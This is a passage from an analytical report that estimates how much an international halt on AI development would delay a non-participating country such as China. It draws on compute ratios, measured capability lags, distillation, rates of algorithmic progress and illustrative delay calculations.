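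A non-participant can also raise its research compute by pooling the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could carry out a training run by the end of 2027 that would otherwise be expected around 2030. Pooling reduces k once and does not change g_N. When compute triples every year, a tenfold reduction in k shortens the fixed delay by 2.1 years. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported no sign, as of August 2026, that China had consolidated its AI projects.

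### A country that leaves the halt late

If a country's compute keeps growing while it complies with a pause, it can catch up faster once it resumes development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause while their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. That falls to 8.6 months if it waits a year before resuming and 5.7 months if it waits two years, because it has more chips to close the same capability gap.

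The parameters are illustrative, and doubling every six months is faster than chip sales are growing now, so the catch-up time would probably shrink more slowly than this. It would stop shrinking only if the agreement also limited how many chips each side could add.

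## The non-participant's starting lag and how fast it closes

Most of the calculations so far started the non-participant level with the leader. Real non-participants usually start behind, and must first reach the frozen frontier, meaning the capabilities the leader had when it stopped. The delay then has two parts:

D = G + (N − 1) × T

G is the time the non-participant needs to reach the frozen frontier, and T is the time the leader would have taken to get from there to the milestone. If G is nine months, N is 2 and T is a year, the non-participant arrives in month 33 instead of month 12, a delay of 21 months. If T is two months instead, the delay is 11 months, nine of which come from the starting lag.

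### Backward and forward gaps

G is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present capabilities, and most published gaps do not measure it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this forward-looking gap from the backward-looking gap, which is the lag. If the leader is d points ahead on some scale of capability, the forward gap is d divided by the follower's future speed, and the backward gap is d divided by the leader's past speed. The two are equal only if the follower goes on to improve as fast as the leader did.

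Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much the two measures of lag can differ. scaling01 placed it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and adjusts for their difficulty. Its preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models released in February and March, which makes the backward gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, with an estimated score of 161. If Chinese models as a group stayed on trend, one would match that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. On Moonshot's own trend, the match would come in late December 2026, after 8.6 months.

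Those forward gaps are measured from April. If a halt had begun on the day Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot would have needed only about five more months to catch up. The forecasts also assume that followers keep advancing at their old pace and keep getting any help they now get from leaders.

A follower has already closed the gap in one skill, building cyber exploits. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind.

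### Measured lags

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 and found that every model at the frontier was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had about the same overall capabilities as a six-month-old OpenAI model.

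Other studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open models are currently Chinese, so these studies also provide some evidence about the gap between the countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score and finds the first publicly available proprietary model that reached it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates the lag for cybersecurity alone, as does AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute.

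| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and US models, general capability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, general capability | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
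| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 3 months |

A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so the date of measurement matters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than the average lag.

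Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) shows the lag of open models falling from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026 on a popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis. But the average lag listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. scaling01 extended the trend lines and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

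### The lag that compute alone predicts

If k is between 5 and 7.5, as the 2025 compute figures suggest, and compute triples every year, the ln(k)/g formula predicts that the follower will be 18 to 22 months behind. For the formula to give a lag of seven months, k would have to be only 1.9.

But the formula leaves out copying. Suppose the follower could copy each of the leader's methods at once, but still had k times less compute for training. The two would have the same software efficiency, and the follower's effective compute would be k times lower. Since the leader's effective compute grows at the rate (1 + α/β) × g, the lag would be

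ln(k) / [(1 + α/β) × g]

With Whitfill and colleagues' α/β of 0.95, this is about half the original prediction. The next table is an illustrative calculation that also assumes that copying takes six months and that training on the leader's outputs triples the follower's effective training compute.

| Assumption | Lag if k = 5 | If k = 7.5 | If k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 18 months | 22 months | 25 months |
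| Follower copies methods after six months | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| Follower copies methods at once | 9 months | 11 months | 13 months |
| Copying after six months, and distillation triples efficiency | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |

Even instant copying leaves a longer lag than most studies measure. The last row comes close to the measured values, so spillovers of a plausible size could reconcile the compute models with the evidence, but so could other explanations.

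### Copying and distillation

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) asks how laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close to them. They could innovate faster than the leaders, replicate the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models, mainly by training on their outputs. Only faster innovation could take a follower past the frontier, although catching up by the other two routes could make it easier to overtake later.

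Replication can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Knowing that something is possible also encourages others to work on it.

Ho doubts that replication makes up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to do research despite copying.

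Distillation looks more powerful. When DeepSeek trained other companies' small models on the outputs of its own R1, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3% for R1. On a benchmark of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and the smallest version scored only 33.8%. Distillation reduced the training compute needed several-fold for science and by far more for mathematics. Ho tentatively concludes that it can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

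Distillation does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further than Ho, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But Ho notes that strong reasoning across many settings usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error.

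### Efficiency, benchmarks and the role of compute

Laboratories short of chips have good reason to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek is known for several. In Edwards and Emberson's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI after about 5.8 × 10^24 operations of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, using an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about 11 times as many. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the comparison does not show how much of Moonshot's efficiency came from its own ideas rather than from copying or distillation.

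Ho expects the leaders to innovate faster overall. They have more compute for experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for local prices. Google and OpenAI also produced the largest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models.

The measured gap is small partly because of the benchmarks used. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which includes non-public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not.

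Kimi K3's record was even more uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in front-end coding tests. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser engine, it never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average.

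Release dates also understate the leaders' advantage. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview about six weeks before the public announcement, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing may delay American releases by another month. Adding these to the gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks gives roughly a year. That is close to the lag predicted in the table for copying without distillation, but well short of 18 to 22 months.

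Compute may also matter less than it does in the models. If the follower's researchers are as good and as numerous as the leader's, the predicted lag is multiplied by the share of AI progress that comes from growing compute. That share is about 90% when Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers, so the predicted lag falls only to 16 to 20 months. The share would have to be 30% to 40% to explain a seven-month lag without any spillover.

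The value of k could also be wrong, since ByteDance or Alibaba may have far more compute than DeepSeek. Or k may have changed recently, and the lag may not yet reflect the change. Ho finds that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, and expects the current American building boom to widen it.

These explanations are compatible, and the measured lags alone cannot show how much each contributes. Spillovers have the most direct evidence, and they explain the discrepancy without any change to how the models treat compute.

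### Whether followers could lead

The cause of the short lag matters mainly if the leader halts. A follower that depends on the leader slows down when it reaches the point where the leader stopped, because it has nothing left to copy, while a follower that makes its own discoveries continues past that point at nearly its old pace.

Suppose the non-participant starts seven months behind with a k of 5, and its compute keeps tripling every year. If its short lag is due to its own efficiency, later milestones still arrive about seven months late. If the lag is due to spillovers, and these end when the halt begins, the delay rises towards the 18 months predicted without them. In the two-equation model used for growing compute, with α and β at 0.5, the non-participant would then be about 9 months behind the leader's old path after one year, 12 after two and 14 after three. In practice, it could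 keep copying until it reached the frontier, so the extra delay would build up later.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months, which assumes that China's progress depends substantially on the leader's. Epoch AI's data since 2023 support that assumption, because no Chinese model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in that time. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. That would make sense if American companies' safeguards block the outputs a follower would need for training.

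There is also evidence of independent progress. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that helps with AI research. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, appeared in October and scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, with only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement learning compute than its predecessor (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That kind of training does not require another company's outputs, though a company's launch announcement is weak evidence about where its gains came from.

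Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may be the most informative case. Few people outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably had little chance to train on its outputs, yet it produced GLM-5.3, with similar abilities, in about five months. However, AISI had found a comparable jump in cyber capability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to paying customers from April. Z.ai could have learned from that model, or from knowing that such abilities were possible.

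Ho thinks that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete fully at the frontier, but does not rule it out, especially after a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. That judgment assumes the leaders keep making progress. If they halt for long enough, even a follower that innovates slowly will overtake them.

The terms of the halt also affect how long the follower takes to catch up. If participants keep selling access to their best models, the follower can keep training on those models' outputs until it matches them. If participants keep their newest models private, G is longer because the frozen frontier is higher than public benchmarks indicate and harder to distil.

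## How the rate and source of algorithmic progress change the delay

Once a non-participant reaches the frozen frontier, it has no leader to copy and depends on new algorithms. The rate of algorithmic progress is one of the least certain inputs to a delay estimate. Published figures for the yearly gain in software efficiency range from about twofold to sixtyfold, partly because they measure different things.

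### Estimates of the rate

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much capability grew, estimate how much of that growth came from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to software, a category that includes better data.

Whitfill and colleagues do this with the time horizon. In their model, time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth of compute and software, so

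s = (growth of time horizon) / γ − (growth of training compute)

This gives an s of 1.265, so software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The value of γ comes from only two model families, and small errors in it have a large effect on s. Unlike many older estimates, this one includes post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. The researchers combined frontier models' capability scores with their training compute to separate the contribution of software from that of compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The AI Futures Project's 2026 model of a compute cut uses tenfold a year, a rough guess. The *International AI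 Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, based on a 2024 study.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It looks at models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. One reader objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less.

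The catch-up rate still helps estimate how long a follower needs to reach the frozen frontier. With a tenth of the leader's training compute, a follower would match an existing capability after 7 to 10 months at the catch-up rates, or 15 months if software improves sixfold a year. The shorter times are close to the measured lags of Chinese models. But the catch-up rate includes gains from copying and from training on leaders' outputs, and those gains end at the frozen frontier, so the estimates of threefold to tenfold improvement a year are a better guide to progress beyond it.

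### Faster progress in 2026

All these estimates use data from before AI systems did much AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this mainly with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from 1.7x to 1.9x, and gives an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x.

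Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

If capabilities improve twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, and simple arithmetic gives the same range. Suppose training compute and software efficiency each tripled every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth a year. Compute still contributes a factor of three, so software must contribute a factor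 of 27, which is three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If software efficiency had instead been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow 300-fold, about 2.5 times as fast on the same scale.

A yearly gain of 300-fold is far above any published estimate, so either software was improving less than tenfold a year before the speed-up, or the speed-up is less than twofold. If software used to improve threefold a year and progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, the new rate would be about sevenfold a year.

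OpenAI's data also show an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's codebase after pretraining alone. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. Part of the fall could come from larger training runs, so it does not show that software is improving seven times faster. As Kaplan points out, the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, where models develop much of their ability to solve problems.

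The effect of a halt depends on what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that as AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. After accounting for this extra research compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, and concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. A non-participant would need both the AI systems and the chips to reproduce Anthropic's speed-up.

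### Whether a compute halt matters if algorithms drive progress

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some people infer that a halt that leaves non-participants with few chips would delay progress only a little, since chips were never the main source of progress.

The share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms depends on how fast algorithms and training compute each improve. If training compute triples every year, algorithms contribute 53% of the growth when they improve 3.5-fold a year and 68% when they improve tenfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest models, algorithms contribute 44% and 59% at those same rates. Algorithms may well be the larger source, but by most estimates compute contributes at least a third.

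Even if capability depended only on algorithms, compute would still matter, because a developer with a tenth of the compute would discover them 2.5 to 5 times more slowly, for an α between 0.4 and 0.7. A halt would delay progress very little only if non-participants could discover algorithms without much compute or get them from someone else, and if those algorithms worked about as well in small training runs as in large ones.

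Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which algorithmic progress results entirely from growing compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a similar possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and this steady growth, more than a steady flow of discoveries, may explain why algorithms seem to improve at a constant rate.

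Historical data cannot show how much algorithmic progress was due to compute, because the number of researchers grew over the same years. Experiments on individual algorithms give more direct evidence.

### Algorithms that help mostly at large scale

The 3.5-fold saving that Josephson and his team measured on a small version of GPT-2 (165 million parameters) came from layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention. They also tested multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It saved no training compute at this size, although developers of much larger models rely on it.

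The experiment shows that some improvements help small models, but it does not directly show that others need large ones, because the team took its figure for the transformer from earlier studies. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though they run fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replied that what leading laboratories now call a small experiment may use hundreds of H100s. That would be enough to reveal many effects of scale, but more than many outsiders can afford.

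Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale itself. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to account for it one improvement at a time. On small models, all the changes they tested together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the individual gains, because some improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76.

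They then compared transformers with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and extrapolating it to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7, and improvements that work at any scale contributed 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

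By this account, a developer limited to small training runs would have gained far less from algorithmic progress than the frontier laboratories did. For runs of 10^16 operations, the gain over the period could be as low as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

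However, the study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The study also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

Data may be an exception to the pattern. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every pairing of a year's public recipe with a year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. A non-participant with few chips could use most of this combined gain. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that better designs were mainly valuable for making larger training runs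 workable.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of scale dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. A leader with both at 100 has a capability of 10,000. A non-participant with the same algorithms but a T of 10 has a capability of 100, because it can use only a tenth of what the algorithms offer. Better algorithms would not help it until it had more compute.

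The same paper also offers an explanation that is less discouraging for a non-participant. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A developer with few chips would look for different algorithms, and past progress is little guide to how many it would find. But Josephson judges that even DeepSeek, with its limited chips, gained most from innovations that work best at large scale.

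### How much the software rate changes the slowdown

The rate of algorithmic progress enters the slowdown factor N through the difficulty parameter β. If software efficiency grows quickly for a given growth in compute, improvements cannot be getting harder very fast. Rearranging the steady-state formula from the time-horizon model, s = (α/β) × g, gives

β = α × (growth of compute / growth of software)

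with both growth rates as logarithms. The table is an illustrative calculation for a non-participant with a tenth of the leader's compute. It puts this β into the formula for N with fixed compute, and assumes that research compute tripled every year in the period used to estimate β.

| Growth of software efficiency per year | β if α = 0.4 | N if α = 0.4 | β if α = 0.7 | N if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
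| 1.5 times | 1.08 | 5.2 | 1.90 | 7.9 |
| 3 times | 0.40 | 3.7 | 0.70 | 6.7 |
| 6 times | 0.25 | 3.3 | 0.43 | 6.2 |
| 10 times | 0.19 | 3.1 | 0.33 | 6.0 |

N changes by only 10% to 16% between threefold and tenfold growth, while changing α from 0.7 to 0.4 nearly halves it. But in the AI Futures Project's simulations, the software rate mattered more than α. Those simulations vary many parameters at once and include human and automated labour, whereas the table changes one parameter at a time and treats compute as the only input.

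Leaving out labour makes β too small. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so its researchers also helped offset the rising difficulty of new improvements. If labour and compute both have an exponent of 0.4 and software triples every year, including labour raises β from 0.40 to 0.57 and N from 3.7 to 4.2.

For the same reason, the accelerated rates of 2026 are the wrong inputs for this formula. If AI assistance caused much of the speed-up, research effort has risen but improvements have not become easier to find. A rate of 27-fold a year with an α of 0.7 would wrongly reduce N from 6.7 to 5.7.

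Scale dependence has the opposite effect. If ten times more training compute makes any given algorithm 1.6 times more valuable, a non-participant with fewer chips needs even better algorithms to match the leader. With software tripling, N then rises from 6.7 to 8.1 for an α of 0.7 and from 3.7 to 4.3 for an α of 0.4.

The software rate affects the delay in years much more than it affects N, because it also changes how long the leader would have taken. Suppose a milestone requires 100 times more effective compute, and the leader's chips are fixed too. At steady growth, the leader needs 4.2 years if its software improves threefold every year and two years if it improves tenfold every year. With an α of 0.7, the faster rate reduces the delay from 24 years to 10, but reduces N only from 6.7 to 6.0.

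This comparison applies when a forecaster knows how much more effective compute the milestone needs. If the forecaster instead extrapolates from the dates of past milestones, they already have an estimate of how many years the leader will take to reach the next one, and a different software rate has a smaller effect.

The rate of efficiency progress also affects whether progress speeds up or fades when a developer gets no more chips or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates this case and finds that AI research speeds itself up indefinitely in 49% of runs. This happens in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs, but existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. If research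 can speed itself up, a non-participant with a fixed stock of chips would progress far faster than today's software rates suggest.

### Algorithms that participants publish or leak

The slowdown factor describes how long a non-participant needs to discover algorithms on its own. Using an algorithm that someone else has discovered takes far fewer resources, because the non-participant only needs to understand the method and train a model with it, without repeating the discoverer's failed experiments.

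A halt may let participants keep discovering such methods, since many proposals set a threshold of training compute and allow anything below it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of them. A lower threshold would stop such models but still allow much algorithmic research, since most experiments are much smaller than a final training run.

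The next table is an illustrative calculation of what happens if participants publish the results. It assumes that a non-participant starts level with the leader but has a tenth as many chips and never gets more. Before the halt, the leader's software efficiency tripled every year, so with fixed chips the leader would have needed 2.1 years to increase its effective compute tenfold. Both α and β are 0.7.

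| Source of the non-participant's algorithms | Time for a tenfold gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Its own research only | 15 years |
| Published algorithms that improve 1.2-fold a year | 15 years |
| Published algorithms that improve 1.5-fold a year | 9 years |
| Published algorithms that improve 2-fold a year | 6 years |
| Published algorithms that improve 3-fold a year | 4 years |

Slow public algorithmic progress doesn't change the delay, because the non-participant could do as well alone. But if participants keep publishing at even a modest fraction of the old pace, they cut the delay by half or more. A non-participant that combined published algorithms with its own discoveries would be faster still. Even if public progress continued at full speed, the non-participant would take about twice as long as the leader, because it has fewer chips for training.

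Patel and Han's small-scale results suggest how fast public algorithms might improve. Patel and Han used only published recipes and datasets, which together improved about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gain would take about six years. Public progress might be slower during a halt, though, because some published methods came from the leading laboratories or imitated their models.

Research below a threshold would also miss some discoveries. An algorithm that works best at large scale can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so participants might discard it or publish it without recognising its value. If they published it, a non-participant able to run larger experiments than the halt allows could discover its benefits.

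Secrecy would limit these spillovers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies may keep algorithms and data secret, or develop methods that work only with their own models and hardware, which would slow the developers behind them. But as long as some progress remains public, those developers continue to improve. Companies already take leakage seriously; according to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as an effort to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

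A halt that restricts only the size of training runs does little to stop participants from discovering algorithms that non-participants can copy. Limiting the compute that participants use for experiments would slow those discoveries.

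## One halt estimated three ways, and which assumptions matter most

Suppose a halt covers 85% of the world's AI compute, and China, which has the other 15%, does not take part. The best Chinese developer is seven months behind the leader, which would have reached some milestone in 24 months without the halt. The methods described so far give delays to that milestone ranging from four months to eight years. No published model combines the inputs in this way, so the results illustrate how the methods differ and are not a forecast.

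### The three estimates

| Method | Delay if Chinese compute stays scattered (k = 7.5) | Delay if China pools it (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the lag | 7 months | 7 months |
| ln(k)/g, with everyone's compute tripling every year | 22 months | 4 months |
| Lag + (N − 1) × 24 months, with fixed compute | 98 months | 16 months |

Counting only the lag means assuming that the follower stays seven months behind the leader's old path, however far away the milestone is. This is reasonable if the follower can progress without the leader's discoveries and gets enough chips to keep up the pace.

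The formula ln(k)/g, which follows from the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, assumes that the non-participant's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's would have. With scattered compute,

ln(7.5) / ln(3) = 1.83 years, or 22 months

With pooled compute, the formula gives a delay of only four months, which is less than the seven-month lag. A newly pooled project would start seven months behind, but it would have enough chips to narrow the gap to four. The delay would therefore be close to seven months for a near milestone and shrink towards four for a distant one.

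The last method assumes that the non-participant gets no new chips. If ten times less compute makes progress six times slower, then 7.5 times less makes it 4.8 times slower, and

7 + (4.8 − 1) × 24 = 98 months

The milestone then arrives ten years after the halt begins instead of two. Pooling reduces N to about 1.4 and the delay to 16 months.

The 98-month estimate also holds only if the participants stay stopped for ten years. If after three years they resume from where they left off, they reach the milestone in month 60, and the delay is 36 months.

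### Varying one input at a time

The next table starts from the fixed-compute estimate and changes one input in each row. The last three rows assume that compute grows and use ln(k)/g instead.

| Change | Delay if scattered (months) | Delay if pooled (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 |
| A tenfold cut slows progress 3.5 times instead of 6 | 55 | 13 |
| A tenfold cut slows progress 8 times instead of 6 | 131 | 18 |
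| Milestone 6 months away | 30 | 9 |
| Milestone 12 months away | 53 | 11 |
| Milestone 48 months away | 189 | 25 |
| Lag of 3 months | 94 | 12 |
| Lag of 14 months | 105 | 23 |
| Everyone's compute doubles every year | 35 | 7 |
| Everyone's compute triples every year | 22 | 4 |
| Everyone's compute grows fivefold every year | 15 | 3 |

If compute is scattered, the estimated delay depends most on whether the non-participant can get new chips and how far away the milestone is. Pooling the compute matters just as much, since it cuts the fixed-compute estimate by 82 months.

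The lag has an additive effect on the delay, while N and the distance to the milestone multiply each other. Each extra month of distance adds 3.8 months of delay if compute is scattered and about 11 days if it is pooled. When everyone's compute grows, the effect of k is also additive, and raising it from 1.5 to 7.5 adds about 18 months.

Uncertainty about N matters far more in the scattered case, where the published interval gives delays of 55 to 131 months, than in the pooled case, where it gives 13 to 18. Better research on how compute affects AI progress would therefore do little to improve the estimate if China pools its chips.

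Choosing the wrong company as the strongest non-participant can cause a larger error than choosing any value in the interval for N. The scattered case uses DeepSeek, with 1% of the world's compute. If ByteDance or Alibaba has three times as much as DeepSeek, k is 2.5 and the delay falls from 98 months to 32. Using the 2026 compute figures instead of those for 2025 has a smaller effect. The two values of k become about 9 and 1.4, and the delays become 116 and 14 months.

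The lag can simply be added to the delay only if the follower catches up by copying. Without copying, a scattered non-participant would take 4.8 times as long to do seven months of the leader's work, or 34 months, and the total delay would be 125 months instead of 98.

In a simulation of military attacks on AI infrastructure, the supply of new chips also mattered most. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute had little effect on when it reached superintelligence, because new chips soon replaced the lost ones. Attacking the chip supply chain produced a peak delay almost ten times as long, and destroying most new compute every month as it came online worked even better. The simulation uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, so it is not independent evidence.

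### Which way the estimates are likely to err

The fixed-compute estimate is too low because it also freezes the leader's chips. It gives a delay of 16 months for a non-participant that never gets another chip. If the non-participant's compute instead doubles every year while the leader's would have tripled, the formula for unequal growth gives a delay of 21 months with pooled compute. These results are inconsistent, because a non-participant that keeps adding compute should catch up sooner than one that doesn't.

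The two-equation model used for growing compute, with α and β at 0.5, shows roughly how large the error is. A leader whose compute triples every year reaches the milestone in 24 months, but would need 64 months with fixed chips. A pooled Chinese project with fixed chips would be 62 months late even if it started level with the leader. The AI Futures Model, which also counts AI's growing contribution to research, gives a similar ratio: when compute growth stops at the start of 2029, superintelligence takes about six years from that date instead of two and a half.

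The error is smaller if the leader's compute would have grown more slowly anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will probably fund tenfold steps, checking the returns before each new one, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step also takes longer to build than the last. But slower growth for everyone would lengthen the delay given by ln(k)/g.

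Some readers of *AI 2040: Plan A* expect much longer delays from controlling chips. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one of them favoured letting algorithms improve while heavily restricting compute, and thought this could delay progress by 15 to 30 years. In the two-equation model, freezing the leader's chips delays a milestone two years away by a little over three years. Cutting them by a factor of 7.5 and then freezing them delays it by about 20 years. A delay of 15 to 30 years is therefore possible for a milestone this close, but only if the restrictions remove most existing chips as well as stopping new ones.

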